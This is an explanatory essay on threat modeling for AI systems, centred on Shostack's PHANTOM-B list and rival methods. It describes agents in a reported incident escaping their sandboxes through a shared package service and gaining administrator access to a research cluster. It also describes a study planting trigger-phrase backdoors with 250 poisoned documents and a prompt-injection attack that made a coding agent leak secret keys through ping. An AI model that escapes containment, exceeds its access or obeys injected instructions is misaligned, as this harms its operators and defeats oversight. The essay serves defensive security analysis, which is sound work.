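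The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and generally trained larger models on more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, so that the model would behave normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

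They did not observe a successful attack with 100 documents, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents were only 0.00016% of its training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how surprising each token is given the text before it. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the triggered models exceeded 200. In further experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

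This is strong evidence that size alone does not protect a model, but it does not show that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt any commercial chatbot. The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from this first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

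Someone who only calls the model can't clean its training data, and ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. Shostack recommends considering training data when choosing a model. Restricting what the model can do also helps, since the restrictions still apply after someone uses the trigger.

Bias can also come from training data, but Shostack separates it from poisoning. A bias is a departure from some baseline that shows up over many outputs, so a team can test for it. For example, it could ask for a hundred pictures of company directors and count how many are white men. People may still disagree about the result, because one person might compare the pictures with today's boards and another with the whole population. Poisoning can leave such averages unchanged and affect the output only when a certain phrase appears, or it can make the model worse at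 everything. Biases usually get in by accident, sometimes through the steps developers take to remove them.

In 2020 Shostack had found very little about bias in Microsoft's guidance, but bias now has its own letter in PHANTOM-B. He sees three risks for a business: giving bad answers, appearing to give them, and breaking the law. The third becomes more likely when bias is combined with over-reliance, for instance if a company lets a model that favours men choose whom to hire. Testing the model once may not be enough. Shostack's *Appsec roundup* (2026) for July and August mentions a study in which hiring agents built on language models developed new biases.

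### What Shostack left out

Missing security engineering is a catch-all meant to send the team back to standard security work, including STRIDE. Shostack argues that adding a language model magnifies ordinary security failures, especially when a team is in a hurry or releases AI-written software that nobody understands. The item seems odd because, according to Shostack + Associates, he had removed from the list everything that standard security work should already catch.

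He also left out defences, because other publications cover them and they change faster than the threats. PHANTOM-B therefore helps only with the second of the four questions, "What can go wrong?", and teams have to look elsewhere for what to do about it.

Shostack intends the eight words as prompts, not categories. A team starts from a general threat, looks for specific instances in its own system, and needn't classify them afterwards. This avoids the trouble practitioners had with perturbation attacks, which they put under four different STRIDE headings. If a hiring tool rejects good applicants because of corrupted data, the team can find the problem under training issues, biases or over-reliance. The drawback is that two teams may file the same problem under different words, so counts per word would mean little.

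The list is short so that people will use it. It fits on a wallet card. In the launch post, Shostack says a team can apply it to any language model deployment in under an hour. In the white paper, he compares it to a photographer's fixed lens, which does one job well. He admits that the way companies were building products in 2026 heavily shaped the list. After the Hugging Face incident, he half-joked that a future version might need a letter for chasing benchmark scores.

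### An expense-approval assistant

In one of the white paper's examples, a model approves an expensive hotel stay after reading a story about a grandmother who thought it better to keep employees loyal than to argue over expenses. The version below is an illustration with invented details and figures.

Suppose a company pays up to $300 a night for hotels. An employee enters the amount in a form, attaches the receipt and writes a justification. The front end sends all of this to a language model along with the travel policy, and the model either approves the claim or refers it to a manager. If the model approves the claim, the payment system pays it. On the diagram, the employee and the manager are external entities. The front end, the model and the payment system are processes, and a data store holds the claims. Everything the employee submits crosses a trust boundary. Suppose an employee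 claims $1,450 for one night, with a justification written to persuade the model that an exception would be kind and normal.

The team then asks what can go wrong, and PHANTOM-B suggests something under every letter:

- The justification could work as a prompt injection, and so could text printed on the receipt.
- The model could misread the amount or invent an exception that the policy doesn't contain (hallucination).
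- The team may have written "never approve more than $300" in the prompt and assumed that the model would obey like a careful clerk (anthropomorphization).
- An auditor could ask why the company paid a claim, and the only record might be the model's own account (non-explainability).
- The model could have learned from bad examples of expense claims, or contain a backdoor (training issues).
- The model can release money without anyone looking (over-reliance).
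- An employee might be able to read other people's claims, or change an amount after approval (missing security engineering).
- The model might be more generous to people who write fluent English (biases).

For the third question, an obvious mitigation is a filter that blocks manipulative text before the model reads it. Suppose the filter stops 95% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 - 0.95^20, or about 64%. A filter that stops 99% would reduce this to about 18%, but over 100 attempts the chance rises to about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter may block the same wording every time, while an employee who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than this calculation suggests.

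A spending limit in ordinary code doesn't depend on the model's answer. Before paying, the payment system compares the amount with $300 and sends anything higher to a manager. This code never reads the justification, so the $1,450 claim fails the check however persuasive the text is and however often the employee tries.

For the limit to work, the payment system must take the amount from the form, compare it with the limit, and pay exactly that amount. If the system instead compared a number supplied by the model and then paid the employee's original figure, a persuasive text could get the model to report $290 while the company paid $1,450. The limit must also apply to the total for each night, because otherwise an employee could split $1,450 into five claims of $290.

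The limit wouldn't stop a false claim for $280. In *Inherent Threats*, Shostack (2024) calls some dangers inherent to an application, such as a banking app's ability to transfer money to the wrong place. Likewise, an expense system can always pay a claim it shouldn't. The company could eliminate the threat of the model approving false claims by having it only sort claims for a human to approve, but that would give up most of the time saved. It might instead accept some small losses and audit a random sample of claims.

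To find out whether it did a good job, the team could temporarily replace the model with code that approves everything and submit the $1,450 claim. If the claim still goes to a manager, the limit doesn't depend on the model. Testing with persuasive texts would check only the filter and the current model, and the results could change with the next version. The team should also check that the manager sees the original amount and the receipt, because the same persuasive text may shape the model's summary.

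## Does AI need new security methods? Arguments and evidence, 2025 to 2026

The spending limit in the expense example is ordinary code that an engineer could have written long before language models existed. Shostack thinks much of AI security is work like this. Other researchers and security organisations have designed new methods for AI because they think the old ones miss too much.

### Shostack's case

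Shostack argues that the four questions don't depend on the technology, that existing data flow diagrams can show an AI system, and that many AI threat catalogues (long published lists of threats or attack techniques) repeat what a team would find with STRIDE. For example, the software security nonprofit OWASP lists disclosure of sensitive information and leaking of a system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) as separate risks in its Top 10 for language models. Shostack points out that both are information disclosure in STRIDE. His colleague Adrienne Dandy writes in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* (August 2026) that a team can ask the same four questions about a web app, a data pipeline or a model from Hugging Face. In client work, she has seen engineers spend an afternoon on a catalogue, find mostly threats they already knew, and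 lose interest.

But he concedes in the same white paper that the flaws of language models seem inherent, and that the best available defences are probabilistic rather than reliable. Dandy goes further and calls the attack surfaces "entirely novel". Both points are compatible with the claim about the four questions, which apply to any system because they contain no knowledge specific to one. A team can ask "What can go wrong?" about a bridge or a chatbot, but it needs other knowledge to recognise that a chatbot may follow instructions in a stranger's document. The disagreement is about how much extra knowledge a team needs, and whether the old defences still work once the team has it.

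### Methods built for AI

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) keeps STRIDE's six threats but redefines the security properties behind them. Availability normally means that a service responds. In *STRIDE-AI*, a model must also produce useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise. By this definition, a poisoned model that promptly answers every request with nonsense is unavailable.

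STRIDE-AI also uses a stricter definition of confidentiality. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' X-rays, then replaces one patient's record with a random one and trains the model again. If the original model is confidential, someone who observes it in use can learn no more about that patient than someone who observes the retrained one. An engineer using plain STRIDE might check who can read the training files but not whether the trained model reveals their contents. The best argument for STRIDE-AI is that STRIDE's familiar terms can lead people to examine the wrong part of the system.

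Mauri and Damiani tried the method on software that predicts equipment failures for a European renewable energy company. Cards at the power stations sign the sensor readings, so an attacker can't easily slip in false ones. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures don't protect them. An attacker who broke into the platform could flip the labels and corrupt the training. The finding is useful, although an ordinary data flow diagram would also show that the labels are added after the readings are signed. Mauri and Damiani reported only this case and did not compare their method with plain STRIDE.

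The new definitions also keep some of the old confusion. Their general table describes perturbation as the stealthy modification of raw data but does not list tampering as a threat to raw data.

MAESTRO is a framework for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), and its makers believe that older methods miss the risks of agents. This view deserves to be taken seriously because an agent may take actions that nobody defined in advance, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) points out. An agent's failures are also hard to reproduce, since they often come from interactions among the model, its memory and outside services. *SoK* (2026), a survey by Kim, Guo and Song of attacks on agents and defences against them, also concludes that agents' flexibility creates problems that traditional software doesn't have.

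*Position* (2026), which calls for a new definition of agent security, gives the example of an agent that receives the command "delete user data". This could be a legitimate request to reset a test system or a prompt injection aimed at the real one. STRIDE's elevation of privilege doesn't quite fit, because the agent may already have permission to delete the data. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who asked and why, which a diagram of permissions doesn't show. The paper therefore proposes that security cover an agent's identity, its task, the course of its actions and its memory.

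MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's Top 10 and Berryville's risk analyses give more detail about particular attacks than Shostack's four short questions can.

Shostack's white paper compares PHANTOM-B with six alternatives, including OWASP's AI Exchange and Google's SAIF, two other collections of AI security guidance. In this comparison, "uniqueness" means roughly how little a tool's threats overlap with one another or with standard lists.

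| Tool | Best suited to | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Uniqueness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | LLM users | low | low | high | low |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM users | high | high | medium | high |
| Berryville, for LLMs | LLM trainers | high | high | high | high |
| OWASP AI Exchange | data scientists | medium | medium | high | medium |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs | developers | low | medium | low | high |
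| Google SAIF | LLM engineers | medium | low | high | high |
| MAESTRO | not evaluated | very high | high | not evaluated | not evaluated |

Shostack assigned these ratings himself, including those for his own tool, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at most of them. They support only part of his firm's complaint about duplication. Dandy names Berryville and SAIF among the catalogues that cause trouble in client work, but Shostack rates both high for uniqueness. SAIF has the same ratings as PHANTOM-B for uniqueness and ease of use, a better rating for detail, and a worse one only for effort to learn.

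The MAESTRO row is the weakest. Shostack rated MAESTRO very hard to learn without evaluating whom it suits, how unique its threats are or how detailed it is. His stated reason is that it doesn't align with the Four Question Framework. That would make it harder to learn for people who already use his questions, but not necessarily for anyone else.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a fuller case for ordinary security engineering. Its authors include researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, and one from Embrace The Red, the blog that described Husky AI. They argue that engineers should treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program. A separate piece of software, called a reference monitor, checks every action the model requests against a written policy before the action happens. The monitor applies the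 policy in the same way whether the model is manipulated, mistaken or malicious.

The authors analysed eleven real attacks on AI products and traced them to violations of older security principles. In one, instructions hidden in a code file told Claude Code, a programming agent, to read secret keys from a developer's machine. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its makers had let it run "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable, without approval. Ping looks up a computer's name before contacting it, and the attacker used that lookup to send the keys out. The agent had more freedom than it needed, which violates the principle of least privilege, and secret data reached an outsider, which violates secure information flow. According to the authors, all eleven attacks violated secure information flow.

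This is good support for Shostack's view that known principles apply to agents. It isn't fully independent, because the authors thank him for feedback. They also argue from past cases without testing their defences. They write that agents do not map naturally onto established security architectures. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs by the time someone installs it. An agent's job depends on what the user asks for and can change halfway through. Somebody has to turn a request in ordinary English into a precise policy, and if a language model does that, the policy becomes as unreliable as the model.

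The expense assistant was an easy case because "no more than $300 a night" is already a precise rule. "Do not share sensitive data" is imprecise because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. Engineers could try labelling the data and tracking the labels, but a language model mixes everything it reads. If it reads a public web page and a private medical record, the safe assumption is that its whole answer is private. After enough steps, every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer help. Both problems are still open research, according to the paper, so engineers can't yet buy or build everything they need to apply the principles, though the principles themselves may be old.

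Hallucination is also outside the paper's scope, while PHANTOM-B includes it. A monitor can stop an agent from sending a medical record to a stranger, but it won't detect errors in a permitted summary of the record.

A stronger objection is that a capable enough model will break whatever confines it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off environments for running untrusted software) shared a service for fetching software packages. The agents used it to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and they also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper's reply is that the sandboxes violated several of its principles, so the incident doesn't prove that containment is hopeless. This is fair, but once people know how an escape happened, they can nearly always find a principle that was violated. The reply would be more convincing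 if someone built a system that followed all of the principles and a strong model then failed to escape from it.

### Unknown attacks

Some critics doubt that any design method can do enough. In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, a blog post for the security company Root Evidence, Grossman (2026) argues that engineers can't design against attacks nobody has invented. The people who designed early databases and web pages did not foresee SQL injection, and researchers have found flaws in encryption algorithms years after their formal approval. He expects that some AI security will likewise be added only after real attacks have shown what matters. His firm sells security scanning, so this conclusion suits its business, but his historical examples are accurate.

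Shostack's white paper does not address Grossman, but its general answer is that PHANTOM-B, "like all models", is meant to be useful rather than perfect. That is enough to justify spending an hour on the list, since finding some problems early is better than finding none. But finishing the list wouldn't justify calling a system safe.

Grossman's practical advice is also close to Shostack's. He would concentrate on the places where AI can act, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems, and constrain it heavily there. Such limits, like the $300 check on hotel claims, don't require anyone to foresee the attack. The two still disagree about budgets, because Grossman thinks spending on theoretical risks takes money away from preventing attacks that cause real losses.

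### Did the method do a good job?

Shostack's fourth question also applies to his own method. He says a team can use PHANTOM-B in under an hour, but a team could finish that quickly and still miss the most important threat. Claims that large cloud companies and banks have validated the list would be more convincing with details such as how many teams took part, what they found, and what similar teams found without it. The white paper reports no trial and says the best way for readers to decide is to try the tool.

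A proper trial would need a way to tell which threats a team had missed. Researchers often ask experts for the right answers, but experts overlook things and disagree. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) instead uses applications with deliberate flaws and compares how many of those flaws two threat modeling tools help to find. Researchers could give PHANTOM-B to some teams and OWASP's list to others, then count the flaws each group finds. This would work well for prompt injection but less well for anthropomorphization, which is difficult to plant in a test application. Researchers have also begun to test the diagrams. After a pilot with 41 students, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment on whether diagrams and a language model's advice help people judge if a threat is real.

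In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly acted against a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had used a chatbot, which misidentified the ship's cargo. Planes were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, and one source told CNN that it "almost started a war". Shostack presented the case as an example of over-reliance and asked whether PHANTOM-B could have stopped it.

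His diagnosis seems right, but he made it knowing what had gone wrong. After an incident, at least one of eight broad words will nearly always fit, and here hallucination fits too. To test the list, a team would have to apply it to the analyst's way of working before the report existed, and then change something as a result.

There is better evidence that people use the four questions than that the questions make systems safer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes them in its threat modeling guidance, and academic researchers use them to introduce threat modeling. This shows that people find the questions convenient to teach and remember, but not that AWS's customers build safer systems because of them.

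The second edition of *Threat Modeling*, due on 2 February 2027, will have two new chapters on language models. Shostack says that roughly half the book is new or substantially rewritten, and that the biggest changes come from a dozen years of teaching and consulting. When someone at one of the world's largest banks asked him "How do I draw a diagram?", for example, he realised that the person wanted to know which sort of diagram to draw and why. Teaching and consulting can make a method much easier to use even if nobody measures whether it finds more threats.

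### Threat models written by language models

Many teams would now rather ask a language model to do the work. Some of the best scores come from *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on 100 AWS system designs. Pairs of security engineers wrote a reference threat model for each design, and the whole dataset took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. The researchers gave the models the code that sets up each system, sometimes adding three worked examples or the code for an architecture diagram. They measured recall, the percentage of the reference answers that the model's answer also contained.

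Given the diagram code and the examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% on STRIDE and 90.0% on OWASP's general Top 10. It scored 49.9% on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against ordinary systems, and 39.1% on codes from a standard list of software weaknesses. STRIDE has six categories and ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, so the near-perfect STRIDE score is much less impressive than it looks. The scores also measure recall, which doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model can list far too many threats without lowering its score.

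Including the diagram code often helped, which modestly supports asking "What are we working on?" first. Without worked examples, the code raised GPT-4.1's OWASP score from 81.9% to 88.1%, though DeepSeek V3's fell from 70.4% to 68.4%. Much stronger models have since replaced all six tested, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. Measuring only recall also remains a problem.

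LLM-based tools did worse in a harder comparison. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) collected 56 threat models from six tools for two systems that identify people by physical features such as their faces. They compared the individual threats with those that human novices and experts had found. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. How people prompted a tool mattered about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

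A threat description can match a human list and still not be useful. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, slides for a July 2025 workshop in Venice, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues suggest that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. A traditional tool might produce only "User can be spoofed". A language model wrote that an attacker could fool the face recognition by holding up a good photograph or video of the user, which is much better. But STRIDE-GPT, a tool built on language models, listed logging every login attempt as a threat, although that is a generic defence. The slides illustrate the problem well but give no sample size or scores, so they can't show how common it is.

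In Shostack + Associates' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* (May 2026), Shostack criticized a single threat model that Anthropic's Claude had written for a small program. It began with "assets at risk" and "likely attackers", the approach he has opposed for years, and its list of assets mixed things worth stealing with methods of attack and their consequences. He called it a bad threat model that was just credible enough to convince a non-expert.

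Shostack is right that the list is muddled. But Claude also found SQL injection, passwords stored as plain text and three other serious flaws, and he doesn't name a threat that it missed. The prompt was a request for a security audit with patches, with no mention of the four questions. Fixing all five problems would make the program safer, even if the threat model was badly organised.

His broader doubts are about consistency and review. In Shostack + Associates' *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, he allows that a language model may be better than no threat modeling, or than threat modeling by untrained people. He expects chatbots to remain poor at the task for some time, but admits that he would not have guessed what they can already do. Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI* describes the firm's course on threat modeling with AI, in which a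 student gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some students received more than 50 pages of output. The students enjoyed working with the chatbots, but nobody wanted to review what they produced.
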